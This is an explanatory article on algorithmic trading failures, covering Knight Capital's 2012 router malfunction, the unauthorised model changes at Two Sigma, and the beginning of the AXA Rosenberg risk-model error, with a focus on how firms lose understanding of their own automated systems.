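# What Algorithmic Trading Failures Show About Firms That Lose Understanding of Their Own Automated Decisions

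## What does it mean for a firm to lose understanding of its own trading?

Algorithmic trading is trading in which software decides at least some features of an order, such as its timing, price or size. Banks, brokers, fund managers and specialist trading firms use it. *Controlling Risk in a Lightning-Speed Trading Environment* (2010), a research letter from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, cites an estimate that algorithms accounted for about 30% of US share trading volume in 2005 and about 70% in 2009. ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, treats professional trading without algorithms as the exception in its *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026).

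Under ESMA's broad definition, trading counts as algorithmic if a computer chooses the price or quantity of an order, even if a person approves every order before it is sent. The definition excludes software that only passes a finished order to an exchange.

Until the early 2000s, most orders on US exchanges travelled by telephone and paper, according to the Chicago Fed's *How to Keep Markets Safe in the Era of High-Speed Trading* (2012), and each person who handled an order could compare it with the current market and spot a clerical error. Automation removed most of those people from the process and made mistakes more expensive. Kirilenko and Lo (2013), in *Moore's Law versus Murphy's Law*, remark that things go wrong "faster and bigger" once computers are involved.

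The principals of trading software are the directors, senior managers and clients on whose behalf or authority it trades. They understand a system if they can say what it is doing and why, what it would do in other conditions, and who changed it. Following a single order helps show how they can lose that ability.

### The path of an order

Suppose a pension fund wants to buy 200,000 shares in one company before the market closes. Its trader sends the instruction to a broker, whose staff enter and track orders in a program called an order management system. The system records the share, the quantity, the start and end times, and any price limit. This record is the parent order, which an algorithm must fill.

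The broker may then itself choose the algorithm and how urgently it trades. *Responses to Frequently Asked Questions Concerning Rule 606 of Regulation NMS*, guidance from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), treats both choices as exercises of the broker's discretion. Suppose the broker picks an algorithm designed to match the day's volume-weighted average price. If the algorithm's forecast puts a tenth of the day's trading between 10:00 and 10:30, it buys a tenth of the order (20,000 shares) in that half hour, perhaps a few hundred at a time. Each of these small orders is called a child order.

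A router, the program that chooses where orders go, sends each child order to an exchange or another trading venue. The venue's matching engine checks it against sell orders and fills all, part or none of it. Reports of the trades go back to the broker and to the clearing firm, the company financially responsible for the trades.

Firms do not always keep these stages separate. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), about a broker that lost more than $460 million after a 45-minute malfunction, describes a router that also sliced orders.

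In Beason and Wahal's (2020) data on brokers' algorithms, 2.3 million parent orders produced 300 million child orders, or about 130 each. The child orders had a notional value (the total market value of the shares in them) of $2.1 trillion, of which $388 billion traded. A client who looks only at completed trades therefore misses more than four-fifths, by value, of what the algorithms sent out.

Firms divide the work differently, and in a small one the same person may do several jobs. A common division looks like this:

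| Who | What they ordinarily see | What they ordinarily do not see |
|---|---|---|
| Client | The parent order and the completed trades | Most child orders, and the settings the broker chose |
| Broker's trader | The parent order, the chosen algorithm and its progress | The code that sets the size and timing of child orders |
| Developer | The code and the test results | The client's reasons, and the firm's total position |
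| Risk manager | Positions and losses, often only after the trades | The reason for any one order |
| Exchange staff | Orders and trades on their own exchange | The parent order, and orders sent elsewhere |

In 2012, researchers at the Chicago Fed interviewed more than 30 people at trading firms, brokers, exchanges, clearinghouses and software vendors. They found that at times no single organisation knew a trading firm's full exposure. Some firms could not calculate their own exposure. They had to gather trade reports from several exchanges, and some exchanges sent these within microseconds, but others took hours or waited until the end of the day.

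The pension fund's order used an execution algorithm, which fills an order that someone has already decided to place. A market-making algorithm continually posts prices at which it will buy and sell, so that the firm can earn the gap between them. A forecasting model predicts how prices will move, and its predictions determine what the firm buys or sells. Staff can compare an execution algorithm's trades with the order it was given and see that it has bought too much. With a forecasting model, there may be no human instruction to compare against, so staff have to work out why the model made a trade, which can be hard.

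### Four questions a principal might be unable to answer

A firm can lose track of what its system is doing now because the system trades so fast. The 2010 Chicago Fed letter describes a US trading firm where, in 2003, an employee who had nothing to do with algorithms switched one on. The firm was insolvent within 16 seconds but took 47 minutes to notice, and its clearing bank had not noticed either. The exact figures deserve some caution because the story comes from an exchange chief executive's remarks at a conference and the firm is unnamed. But the same letter quotes a former SEC official's estimate that a two-minute delay in trade reports leaves room for hundreds of thousands of trades worth billions of dollars, which makes the story plausible enough.

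A firm can know what its trading system is doing without knowing why. If the system is selling because the price fell below a threshold, that only partly explains the sales. A manager deciding whether to let the selling continue also needs to know whether the price was real, whether someone chose the threshold deliberately, and whether the strategy is meant to sell at that point. A developer may know the first two and a trader the third.

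Understanding a trading system also includes knowing what it would do under stress, in conditions that have not yet occurred. Past trades alone cannot show this, because a strategy may behave well for years in calm markets but contain code that runs only in a panic. Firms therefore run simulations. The UK Financial Conduct Authority's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) looked at ten firms that trade for their own account. Some invented stressful scenarios, some replayed historical ones, and some did both. Firms that used another company's algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and some had a poor technical understanding of how the vendor had developed the software.

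The last question is who changed the system, which is partly a matter of record-keeping. According to the Chicago Fed, a Credit Suisse trader who was also a programmer altered an algorithm's parameters in 2007, setting off a loop that sent 600,000 messages to the New York Stock Exchange in 20 minutes. ESMA warns that a system can also change gradually, as a series of small recalibrations adds up to a material change in a model's output that nobody has tested. Even if the log accurately records each small change, the firm can end up with a system that nobody decided to build.

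All four questions leave open who has to know the answer. A programmer may fully understand an algorithm that the directors do not, and it would be odd to expect every director to read code. A reasonable standard is that the principals can get a correct answer from someone in time to act on it. By that standard, a firm that works out the cause of a failure three weeks later has recovered its understanding but lacked it on the day. A firm that bought an algorithm it never understood had no understanding to lose, but its practical position is much the same.

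### Containment without understanding

Containment means stopping or limiting the harm a system does, whether or not anyone knows the cause. A hypothetical example shows how much containment can differ from understanding.

A small firm runs one forecasting model, with a limit that prevents it from holding more than £2 million of any one company's shares. On Tuesday at 11:02 the model starts buying shares in a bakery chain. By 11:09 it holds £2 million of them, and the limit rejects further buy orders. The firm sells the shares and loses £30,000, so the limit has successfully contained the loss.

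However, nobody can say why the model tried to buy the bakery's shares. A data supplier may have sent a wrong price, or a colleague may have altered a setting on Monday. The model may also have found a real pattern and been working as intended, in which case the firm has nothing to repair. If the firm restarts on Wednesday without finding the cause, the limit will catch the same fault in the same form, but not a fault that buys £1.9 million of shares in each of 40 companies, for a total of £76 million. A limit protects only against the kinds of harm that somebody thought of when setting it, and a firm learns about other kinds by finding the cause.

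Conversely, an engineer may know which line of code is at fault but have no way to stop the program.

The Chicago Fed found a case similar to the bakery's in its interviews. One firm added more pre-trade checks after an algorithm ran out of control. It then had a second runaway algorithm, caused by a bug that someone had introduced while correcting the code behind the first. Evidently the firm had found a fault but did not know what its corrected code would do.

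Firms also seem to vary less in containment than in understanding. The FCA judged that all ten firms in its review had adequate controls on orders before they reached the market, but compliance staff at some of them knew too little about the technology to challenge how the algorithms traded. This evidence is only suggestive, because compliance staff are just one of several groups whose understanding matters.

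The main controls are these:

- A pre-trade limit is an automatic check on size, price or total exposure, which runs before an order reaches the market. The trading firm, its clearing firm and the exchange can each apply one.
- A hard block is a limit that the trader cannot override. A soft block is a warning that the trader can.
- A kill switch cancels a firm's open orders and stops it from sending new ones. It does not reverse trades that have already happened.
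- A trading halt, or circuit breaker, is a pause in trading that an exchange imposes on everyone.
- An audit trail is a time-stamped record of orders, changes and trades, from which investigators can reconstruct events.
- An algorithm inventory is a firm's list of its trading algorithms, with each one's purpose, owner, approved users and limits.

Limits, kill switches and halts are tools of containment. Audit trails and inventories serve understanding, and neither will stop an order.

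Two sets of rules make many of these controls compulsory. In the US, the SEC's Market Access Rule, adopted in *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers with Market Access* (2010), requires brokers to control the risks of sending orders to markets. In the EU, *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, sets out how firms must organise, test and control algorithmic trading. The UK has kept RTS 6 in its own law.

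The two aims sometimes overlap. To shut down one faulty algorithm and leave the rest running, a firm has to know which algorithm sent which order. Otherwise, it must either stop them all or guess which one is faulty. The European Commission therefore made this knowledge part of its kill-switch requirement.

### How far to trust the published accounts

Most of what outsiders know about particular failures comes from enforcement orders, in which a regulator sets out what a firm did, which rules it broke and what it must pay. These orders are unusually detailed, sometimes down to the server and the minute, but most are settlements. Knight consented to the SEC's order "without admitting or denying the findings", which is the usual wording in American settlements.

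For more than 50 years, the SEC settled only with firms that promised not to deny its allegations in public, so a firm's silence about an order from that period is weak evidence that it agreed with the order. The SEC (2026) dropped this condition on 18 May 2026 and said it would not enforce existing promises, though it still does not generally require admissions.

British cases differ somewhat. When the FCA fined Citigroup's London trading arm over a mistaken order, the bank did not dispute the findings, finanzen.at reported. But the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024) records a 30% discount, worth about £11.9 million, for agreeing to resolve the matter. A firm might accept some findings it doubts to get a discount that large.

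The timings and quantities in these documents are probably their most reliable part, since they come from trading records that the firm also holds. Statements about cause need more care. A regulator writes an order to establish that a firm broke a rule, so it gives each missing control a paragraph and may give little space to a cause that broke no rule. It is also much easier, after a disaster, to find a check that would have prevented it than to say how many firms lacked the same check and came to no harm.

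A larger problem is that only some failures lead to an order. The Chicago Fed pointed out in 2010 that many errors may stay out of public view because a large number of high-frequency trading firms are privately held, use their own technology and have no customers. Its interviews two years later support this. Two-thirds of the proprietary trading firms, two of the four clearing firms and every exchange that it spoke to had experienced at least one errant algorithm. The researchers found no clear pattern in the causes. The sample was small and not random, but it suggests that there are far more incidents than the public cases, and that they are messier.

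Failures that a control stopped early are the rarest in the record. If a limit catches 99 bad orders out of 100, those 99 cost little and are not investigated. The one it misses becomes a case, and someone who read only the cases would conclude that the limit does not work. Enforcement orders can therefore show that a control failed, and often how, but not its failure rate.

Supervisors' reviews correct for some of this, because they cover firms that have not had a disaster. The FCA's review of ten firms is the best recent example. It began with the firms' self-assessments, which the regulator followed up with data requests and meetings. The published version does not give results for individual firms or a count of incidents.

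## What happened at Knight Capital?

Knight Capital was one of the largest share-trading firms in the United States when its order router malfunctioned on 1 August 2012. In 2011 and 2012 it accounted for about 10% of all trading in US-listed shares, partly for customers and partly for itself, and the router alone accounted for 1% or more. In its October 2013 order, which remains the most detailed public account of the day, the SEC traced the malfunction to code that Knight had stopped using nine years before it occurred.

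### An old function and a reused flag

Knight's router, SMARS, split parent orders into child orders and sent them out. Knight stopped using one of its functions, Power Peg, in 2003 but left the code on the live servers, where an order carrying the right instruction could still start it.

Accounts differ on what Power Peg was for. Henrico Dolfing (2019) describes it as a test program that deliberately bought high and sold low to move prices. *The Knight Capital Disaster*, which is partly based on second- or third-hand accounts from Knight insiders, describes it as a tool for manual market making that kept renewing an order at a fixed price. The SEC did not say what it was for, and the failure can be explained without knowing.

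While Knight was using Power Peg, a counter added up the shares traded for each parent order and stopped the child orders once the parent order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to an earlier point in the SMARS code to use it elsewhere. Nobody then tested whether Power Peg still stopped when it should.

Suppose a customer wants to buy 500 shares and Power Peg sends child orders for 100 at a time. It should stop after five child orders, but without the counter it keeps buying for as long as anyone is willing to sell. Power Peg had this fault from 2005, but it did no harm for seven years because no orders were reaching Power Peg.

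In 2012 the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) was preparing a Retail Liquidity Program, which offered better prices to attract small investors. Knight wrote new SMARS code so that its customers could take part from the first day, 1 August. Orders for the programme needed a flag, a yes-or-no field that would direct SMARS to the new code. Knight reused the flag that had once switched on Power Peg. It meant to delete the Power Peg code at the same time, so that the flag would activate only the new code.

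The plan was safe only if all eight servers received the new code. Knight began installing it on 27 July, a few servers at a time on successive days, but a technician failed to copy it to one of them. No second technician checked the work. Knight also had no written procedure for installing code on SMARS, although other groups at the firm had their own procedures.

*The Knight Capital Disaster*, an insider account, gives a more elaborate version of the technician's mistake. It says that an installation script could not connect to a server that was down for maintenance, skipped it and reported success. *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026), a computer science paper, repeats the silent script failure as fact. The SEC found only that a technician did not copy the code. The script story may be true, and it would explain why the technician noticed nothing wrong, but the insider account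 is not reliable on details, since it gives Knight ten servers where the SEC counted eight.

On the morning of 1 August, nobody at Knight knew that SMARS would handle the same order differently depending on which server received it.

### Forty-five minutes of trading

When the market opened at 9:30, the seven updated servers handled the new orders correctly. On the eighth, the flag started Power Peg, which sent child orders without stopping. Another part of Knight's system recorded that the parent orders had been filled, but it could not pass this information to SMARS.

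Power Peg processed 212 small parent orders from retail customers. In about 45 minutes, they led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks, for more than 397 million shares. Each parent order produced an average of roughly 19,000 trades and 1.9 million shares. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It also had a short position of about $3.15 billion in another 74, meaning it had sold shares it did not own and would have to buy back.

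Trading on this scale moved prices. In 75 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than 20% of the volume and contributed to price moves of more than 5%. In 37 of those, Knight accounted for more than half of the volume and the price moved by more than 10%. *Slow-Moving Capital and Execution Costs* (Bogousslavsky, Collin-Dufresne and Saglam, 2015) found that, among the stocks in which Knight built up large positions, those it bought rose by about 4% during the malfunction and those it sold fell by about 4%. Prices took a day to recover, but institutions' trading costs stayed significantly higher for more than a week.

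Knight's own orders had therefore moved prices against it, raising them when it bought and lowering them when it sold. The exchange cancelled only trades at least 30% away from the opening price, which covered six of the 140 stocks it reviewed, according to Bloomberg News' *Knight trading loss linked to dormant software*. Goldman Sachs agreed to buy Knight's unwanted shares at a discount.

Knight first put its loss at $440 million. The SEC puts it at more than $460 million, about 7% of the combined long and short positions. Knight Capital Group's *Form 10-K*, its annual report for 2012, gives $468.1 million including legal and professional costs. The firm also wrote down the value of its businesses by $143 million. On 6 August a group of investors put in $400 million to keep it in business, in exchange for stock convertible into 73% of the company. With that deal Knight "essentially handed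 over control", according to the Associated Press' *Knight Capital's software snag causes big 3Q loss* (2012). Knight merged with a rival, GETCO, the following July.

Knight and the SEC described the damage to the broker's finances differently. Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital Group Calls In Consultants To Review Systems* (2012) reproduces a quarterly filing in which Knight wrote that its brokers had met their net capital requirements "at all times". Net capital is the reserve of liquid funds that a broker must hold. The SEC later found "significant net capital problems". Both statements could be true, since a firm can have a problem without falling below the minimum, but the filing alone would have left readers less worried.

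### What the staff could see

The first signs came before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had received some orders for the new programme that were meant for early-morning trading, separate from the 212. As SMARS processed them, from about 8:01, an internal system began emailing a group of staff. By 9:30 it had sent 97 emails, each of which referred to SMARS and gave the error as "Power Peg disabled".

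Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they came in. The SEC concluded that a procedure for monitoring them could have prevented the event. That is plausible, though easier to see in hindsight. Anyone reading the messages that morning would have had to know that Power Peg should no longer exist on any server, and the word "disabled" could easily have sounded reassuring. Knight's failure to use the messages after 9:30 is harder to excuse, because its technologists were by then searching for the faulty component and had 97 messages that named it.

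After the open, the unwanted shares collected in Knight's 33 Account, which temporarily held several kinds of positions, including trades that Knight's systems could not match to the unfilled part of any parent order. Power Peg's trades ended up there because it was trading for parent orders that were already filled. Senior staff saw the account growing at the open, but because it held positions from several sources, they could not quickly work out what the positions were or where they were coming from.

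Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account's gross position, which is the sum of its long and short positions. If the $6.65 billion had built up evenly over 45 minutes, the position would have grown by about $2.5 million a second and passed the limit in about 0.8 seconds.

The build-up was uneven. *Trading Program Ran Amok, With No ‘Off’ Switch* (Silver-Greenberg, Popper and de la Merced, 2012), a *New York Times* report, compared trading volume on the exchange that morning with the previous week's average. Volume was 12% above average in the first minute, 116% above by the third, and six times greater at its 9:58 peak. So Power Peg probably started slowly. But even at a hundredth of the average rate of build-up, the account would have passed $2 million in under a minute and a half.

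When the holding account passed its limit, the orders continued because Knight had not connected the limit to anything that could block them. Knight also had no limit on the whole firm's exposure that would stop trading automatically. A firm might reasonably hesitate to let one small holding account shut down a router that handles 1% of the US market. But a firm-wide limit could have been much higher and still useful. At the average rate at which the position grew, a $500 million limit would have stopped the orders after about three and a half minutes, with less than a tenth of the final position built up. Knight knew how to build such a control, since one of its trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their losses passed a limit.

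To monitor positions across the firm, Knight relied on people watching PMON, a program that showed positions after the trades had happened. PMON gave no automatic alerts and did not display limits, so a person looking at the 33 Account had to know already that its maximum was $2 million. When trading was heavy, PMON fell behind and gave inaccurate figures. Senior staff could therefore see that something was badly wrong, but not exactly how large the position was or which system was producing it.

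Knight had checks for mistaken orders in its customer interface, its order management system and the system that filled customers' orders internally. All of these came before SMARS. They could examine the 212 parent orders, but those orders were correct, and the fault arose after these checks.

SMARS had one relevant control, which stopped an order's price limit from being more than 9.5% worse than the best market price when the parent order arrived. The control did not apply to orders that Knight received before the open for the opening auction, including the 212 orders. Even if it had applied, it would not have helped much, because thousands of unwanted trades can take place close to the market price.

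The SEC suggested a simpler check, comparing the orders leaving SMARS with those that had entered it. If 500 shares go in and 5,000 come out, something is wrong, and the check can stop the router without any information about flags, counters or Power Peg. Of the measures the SEC thought could have helped, this one seems to depend least on predicting the fault.

### Removing the code that worked

Knight's staff received warnings from people inside and outside the firm. Duncan Niederauer, the exchange's chief executive, said that the exchange contacted Knight "within minutes" of the open, and some Knight employees sent alarmed messages to their managers, Silver-Greenberg and colleagues reported. But the firm had no procedure for such an incident, including guidance on when its technologists should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market. So the technologists tried to find and repair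 the fault while SMARS went on trading.

In one attempt, they uninstalled the new code from the seven servers that had it. It was reasonable to suspect that code, because Knight had introduced it that week and orders had gone wrong on the first morning of its use. Going back to the previous version is also a standard remedy, because it can work even if nobody has found the fault.

In this case it spread the fault to the other servers:

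| | Seven updated servers | Eighth server |
|---|---|---|
| At the open | New code; the flag selects the Retail Liquidity Program | Old code; the flag starts Power Peg |
| After the removal | Old code; the flag starts Power Peg | Old code; the flag starts Power Peg |

The old version of SMARS had worked in July because no orders carried the flag then. Flagged orders began arriving on 1 August and kept arriving after the technologists had removed the new code. To restore the July conditions, Knight would have had to stop sending flagged orders to SMARS as well as return to the old software.

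The SEC found that the removal "worsened the problem" but did not say when it took place. It also did not say how much of the loss came from this attempted repair rather than the original mistake, and the split remains unknown. The SEC describes the 212 orders as ones that Knight received before the open, which does not quite fit its finding that the removal caused additional incoming orders to start Power Peg on the seven servers. Some of the 212 may still have been waiting inside Knight's systems, or one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

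Knight still implied in its public statements that the new software was at fault. On 2 August, Knight Capital Group (2012) announced that the problem was "related to Knight's installation of trading software" and that it had removed this software from its systems. Both statements were literally correct, but a reader would naturally conclude that the new program was faulty and that removing it had fixed the problem. The SEC found that the program had processed orders correctly on all seven servers and that removing it had done harm. Knight's annual report, published the next year, described the event in nearly the same words as the announcement.

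Outsiders also got the cause wrong. Nanex, a market data firm, studied the public record of trades in August 2012, and Durden, of the blog ZeroHedge, reposted its analysis. Nanex noticed regular patterns of buying and selling and concluded that Knight had accidentally released a program for testing its new software. It thought the sudden drops in trading at 9:48 and 9:52 were moments when Knight restarted the system. Its detailed description of the trading may well be accurate, but the cause it inferred does not match the SEC's findings. Nanex could not have learned from trade data that one server had missed an update.

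### The earlier error and the reviews

Knight had a smaller accident ten months earlier. Over a weekend in October 2011, it used test data to practise recovering from a disaster. On Monday morning, its Lead Market Making desk was mistakenly still using that data to generate automatic quotes for real shares. Knight lost nearly $7.5 million.

The firm responded by restricting that system to market hours, making it stop quoting after a trade, and adding a check of the test data to its disaster-recovery checklist. These repairs were reasonable, but each applied only to that one system or exercise. In the SEC's view, Knight should also have asked whether it could stop mistaken orders from any system, whatever the cause. In the press release that the SEC (2013) issued with the order, Daniel Hawke, an SEC enforcement official, said that brokers must look at each component and "ask themselves what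 would happen if the component malfunctions".

A broader inquiry in 2011 would have had a fair chance, though not a certain one, of reaching SMARS. Even without discovering Power Peg, investigators could have noticed that there were no automatic controls between the router and the market.

The Market Access Rule, most of which took effect in July 2011, already required Knight to review whether its controls were adequate. Before that date, Knight's compliance department discussed the firm's controls with business and technology staff and decided that the controls satisfied the rule. This assessment largely consisted of listing the existing controls and confirming that each worked as intended. It did not consider what would happen if SMARS malfunctioned, or that PMON could not block an order. PMON could pass such a review because Knight had never intended it to block orders.

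Later reviews had the same gap. Knight adopted written review procedures in August 2011, but its staff disagreed about whether some of the procedures required them to evaluate a control or only to record that it existed. The reviewers also lacked a reliable description of what they were reviewing. The first narrative account of Knight's controls, in September 2011, left out its Electronic Trading Group, a major source of its orders. A draft the following January left out the Lead Market Making desk, which had lost the $7.5 million three months earlier. Knight added the desk in July 2012, after more mistaken trades there. Staff had to spend considerable time filling in and correcting the document before they could evaluate anything.

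The Market Access Rule also requires a broker's chief executive to certify each year that its controls comply. Knight's chief executive signed a certificate in March 2012, but it stated only that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule. The SEC found the certificate defective because a firm can have such processes and still not comply. The SEC accepted that the wording was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed, and that he believed he was certifying compliance.

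The chief executive based his certification on reviews that had never considered a failure of SMARS, so better wording would not have made the certificate more informative. Before signing, he received a report on those reviews in which eight senior employees gave their own certifications, with a similar drafting error. All eight believed that Knight complied. The chief executive also knew that the description of the controls was still being revised.

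The Knight case was the SEC's first under the Market Access Rule, and the SEC had issued no formal guidance on the rule, as the law firm WilmerHale pointed out in *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC*. WilmerHale also noted that the findings about installing code and retesting unused code resembled Regulation SCI, a separate proposal on the technology of exchanges and certain other market participants. The SEC had not yet adopted that proposal in 2013, and it would not have applied to every broker. Knight could therefore argue that it had no clear notice of those duties. The argument does not extend to the missing firm-wide limit, because the Market Access Rule expressly required controls that would block orders above a preset threshold.

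Knight paid a $12 million penalty, less than 3% of what it had lost in the 45 minutes. It also agreed to hire an independent consultant to review its software development, order routers, its firm-wide limits and its plans for responding to incidents.

### What ended the orders and what explained them

The SEC clearly explained in its order why the orders began, but about how they ended it wrote only that Knight "stopped sending the orders", without identifying who made the decision or what they switched off. It found that Knight had no procedure for halting SMARS in response to the router's own abnormal behaviour, so whoever acted was presumably improvising.

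Other accounts fill this gap in incompatible ways. Slashdot's *Knight Trading Losses Attributed To Old, Dormant Software* (2012) quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report that exchange officials called Knight at about 9:35, and had to call several times "before deciding to shut the firm off". If so, the exchange ended the episode, but the newspaper's sources were anonymous. According to *The Knight Capital Disaster*, somebody decided at 10:15 to stop trading for the day and used a kill switch. This is hard to square with the traders and other insiders who asked Silver-Greenberg and colleagues, two days after the event, why Knight had apparently had no such switch. (By December, exchanges in the US and Europe were introducing their own, Flanagan (2012), in *Exchanges Bank on ‘Kill Switches’ to Prevent Future Trading Knightmares*, reported.)

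Even the time when the orders stopped is uncertain. The SEC's figure of 45 minutes would put it at about 10:15. But Nanex thought someone had stopped the program just before 10:00, and the *New York Times* figures show volume falling sharply after 9:58 and approaching its usual level by 10:15. Perhaps Knight or the exchange cut off most of the orders at about 9:58 and the rest later, but no published source establishes this.

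Whatever stopped the orders does not seem to have required anyone to know about Power Peg. The exchange could have disconnected Knight without knowing how its router worked, and Knight could have disconnected SMARS without knowing which server was at fault. The search for the cause may have prolonged the damage, since the technologists kept the router running while they looked, and one of their repairs made the damage worse.

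On 2 August, Knight's chief executive, Thomas Joyce, told Bloomberg Television that the failure was an infrastructure problem, "more of a networking problem" than a fault in the firm's trading models, but he did not identify the specific cause. By 14 August, Bloomberg News had learned from two people briefed on the matter that an installation had reactivated old software, and that Knight's staff had looked through eight sets of software before working this out. Knight had started an internal review by then but had not publicly explained the cause.

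The SEC described the counter, the flag and the eighth server in its order, issued 14 months after the event. It did not say how investigators had found the cause, or when anyone at Knight first connected the losses with Power Peg.

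## How can a faulty strategy run for years unnoticed?

Knight's router traded so heavily that the stock exchange noticed within minutes. A faulty strategy can also send orders of ordinary size at an ordinary pace. It buys too much of one share and too little of another, but every trade goes through properly and clients' accounts rise and fall much as usual. Faults like this lasted 21 months at Two Sigma and about two and a half years at AXA Rosenberg, both American investment managers.

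### The open database at Two Sigma

Two Sigma managed about $60 billion when the trouble became public in October 2023, according to Bloomberg's *Two Sigma Faces SEC Scrutiny Over Rogue Researcher, WSJ Says*. Its modellers build the forecasting models that guide its trading for clients. In January 2025, the SEC settled its case against Two Sigma with an order that described how the firm had lost control of some of these models.

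A forecasting model consists of code, which sets out the calculation, and parameters, which are stored numbers that set how strongly parts of the model affect its output. Suppose a model forecasts a share's return as 0.3 times last week's return plus 0.1 times the latest change in earnings. The formula is code, and 0.3 and 0.1 are parameters. Someone could reverse the effect of last week's return on the forecast by changing 0.3 to -0.3, without changing the code.

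Two Sigma kept its model code in a secure file. The parameters of machine-learned models, which software calculates from data, became too large for that file, so the firm moved them to a database that many employees could edit. After a model passed the firm's approval process, an employee could therefore make it behave quite differently without changing its approved code.

Staff at Two Sigma began warning about the database in March 2019. The firm took four years to deal with the problem, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Ex-Two Sigma Quant Charged With Fraud by Federal Prosecutors* (2025). During that time, its managers could describe a model's approved design correctly and still be wrong about what the model was doing.

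The SEC found that one modeller changed parameters in 14 live models without authorisation between November 2021 and August 2023. As a result, some funds gained more than $400 million and others lost about $165 million.

The firm tried to tighten its procedures partway through. From June 2022, a modeller who wanted to change a live model's parameters had to file a ticket, or logged request, and an engineer would make the change. However, the engineers carried out the requests without reviewing them. A reviewer would have needed to know what the parameter did and compare the model's forecasts before and after the change. The modeller therefore still made the decision alone. The ticket system may even have made the models look better controlled than before, since a completed ticket is easy to mistake for an approval.

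The unauthorised changes went on for another 14 months. In August 2023 Two Sigma began to monitor parameter changes, which revealed the modeller's changes. Such a monitor can simply store each parameter's approved value, compare it with the live value, and report any difference to someone other than the modeller. Nobody has to guess what a harmful change would look like. A firm that often retrains its models will get many reports of harmless changes, so it still needs someone who can tell which ones matter. Even so, four years seems a long time to go without a monitor after the first warning.

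Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in penalties and voluntarily repaid $165 million to the funds and accounts that had lost money.

### How one number can double a bet

A small change to a parameter can alter what a firm buys. For example, a firm might have a good model that forecasts a 1.0% rise in a shipping company's shares, and a modeller might then build a new model that forecasts a 1.1% rise. Only 0.1 percentage points of that forecast is new, and the rest repeats the old model's forecast.

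The firm adds its models' forecasts together, so it needs to avoid counting the same information twice. It does this by decorrelation, which means subtracting from the new forecast the part that the old model has already supplied. A decorrelation parameter, *d*, sets how much to subtract:

new model's contribution = 1.1% − *d* × 1.0%

The firm approves the model with *d* set to 1. Later, somebody sets it to 0. If the firm buys £1 million of shares for each percentage point of the combined forecast, the results are:

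| | *d* = 1 | *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model's forecast | 1.0% | 1.0% |
| New model's contribution | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| Combined forecast | 1.1% | 2.1% |
| Shares bought | £1.1 million | £2.1 million |

The firm now holds almost twice the position it would have chosen and believes two separate models support the trade. Real decorrelation uses statistical relationships across thousands of shares, but switching it off has a similar effect.

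If the shares rise by 1%, the firm makes £21,000 instead of £11,000. A manager who judges each model by the profit on the shares bought on its signal will credit the new model with £11,000 instead of £1,000. It looks eleven times better because it is copying a good model. If the shares fall by 1%, the firm loses £21,000 instead of £11,000, but the new model will still build up an impressive record as long as the old model is right more often than not.

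The extra risk is harder to see than the extra profit. Two unrelated bets that each typically gain or lose £20,000 will together typically gain or lose about £28,000 (£20,000 × √2), because one often offsets part of the other. If the two bets are really the same bet, the figure is £40,000. A firm that mistakes them for unrelated bets will underestimate how much it can lose in a bad month.

The usual controls on orders would not detect any of this. A position of £2.1 million may be well within the firm's limits, and the child orders add up exactly to the parent order. After Knight's failure, the SEC suggested comparing incoming and outgoing orders, but in this case they would match.

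### The allegations against Jian Wu

In September 2025 American authorities brought two cases against Jian Wu, a former senior vice president at Two Sigma. The SEC's *Quantitative Model Developer Charged with Defrauding Registered Investment Advisers* (2025) summarises the regulator's civil complaint, which alleges that Wu secretly altered at least 14 models he had created or helped create. He allegedly told the firm that these models produced unique forecasts, when his changes had made them effectively replicate the forecasts of other Two Sigma models. Investment Executive's *Quant developer allegedly duped firm* describes the alleged aim as making the models seem to generate "unique alpha", meaning returns that the firm's other models would not have found.

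Prosecutors charged Wu with wire fraud, securities fraud and money laundering, each of which carries a maximum of 20 years in prison. In *Quant At Investment Management Firm Charged With Securities And Wire Fraud*, the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York also alleges that he tested his models on data that misrepresented how they would perform after release. If so, the firm's approval process was unreliable even before anyone changed the live parameters. Prosecutors also allege that when the firm uncovered the scheme, he made further changes to hide the earlier ones.

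These are allegations, and Wu has disputed the firm's account. ThinkAdvisor reports that in a December 2023 court petition, he blamed any loss on Two Sigma's "abysmally weak controls and reckless investments decisions" and said that researchers commonly changed their models without approval. He also blamed a feud between the firm's two founders. Two Sigma had told regulators in March 2023 that the feud was affecting employees' ability to carry out important research and engineering projects. The feud may have delayed fixing the database, but no published evidence connects the two, and the first warnings came four years before the March 2023 filing.

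Wu's description of the controls is similar to the SEC's. It would not answer the charge that he misdescribed his models, but if he is right that others did the same, the firm's problem extended beyond 14 models. The open database made this possible, but it does not prove that anyone else did it.

His pay shows how much the firm valued the models at the time. By his own account he earned $4.2 million in 2020 and $2.8 million in 2021, and prosecutors put his 2022 pay at about $23 million. An eightfold rise in one year implies that someone at Two Sigma had reviewed the models' apparent contribution and accepted it as real.

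Wu was a fugitive when prosecutors announced the charges. West Side Spirit's *UES Finance Executive, Now a Fugitive, Indicted for Massive Hedge Fund Fraud* (2025), published two weeks later, reported that his whereabouts were unknown and that the government was seeking to confiscate his Manhattan flat. Neither case seems to have had a ruling since.

### The missing risk at AXA Rosenberg

AXA Rosenberg's fault began as an ordinary programming mistake. The firm managed shares for institutions with a model that made investment decisions largely without human involvement. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of AXA Rosenberg Group LLC* (2011), the model had three parts. The Alpha Model judged companies by their earnings and valuation. The Risk Model estimated the risks specific to each company and the common factor risks, which affect many companies at once, such as a fall in the oil industry.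 The Optimizer weighed the expected returns against the risks and recommended a portfolio.

In April 2007 the firm introduced a new Risk Model. Some parts of it sent figures to the Optimizer as decimals and others as percentages, so the Optimizer had to convert the decimals before using them. Two programmers wrote the code connecting the two programs and made an error that left some decimals unconverted.

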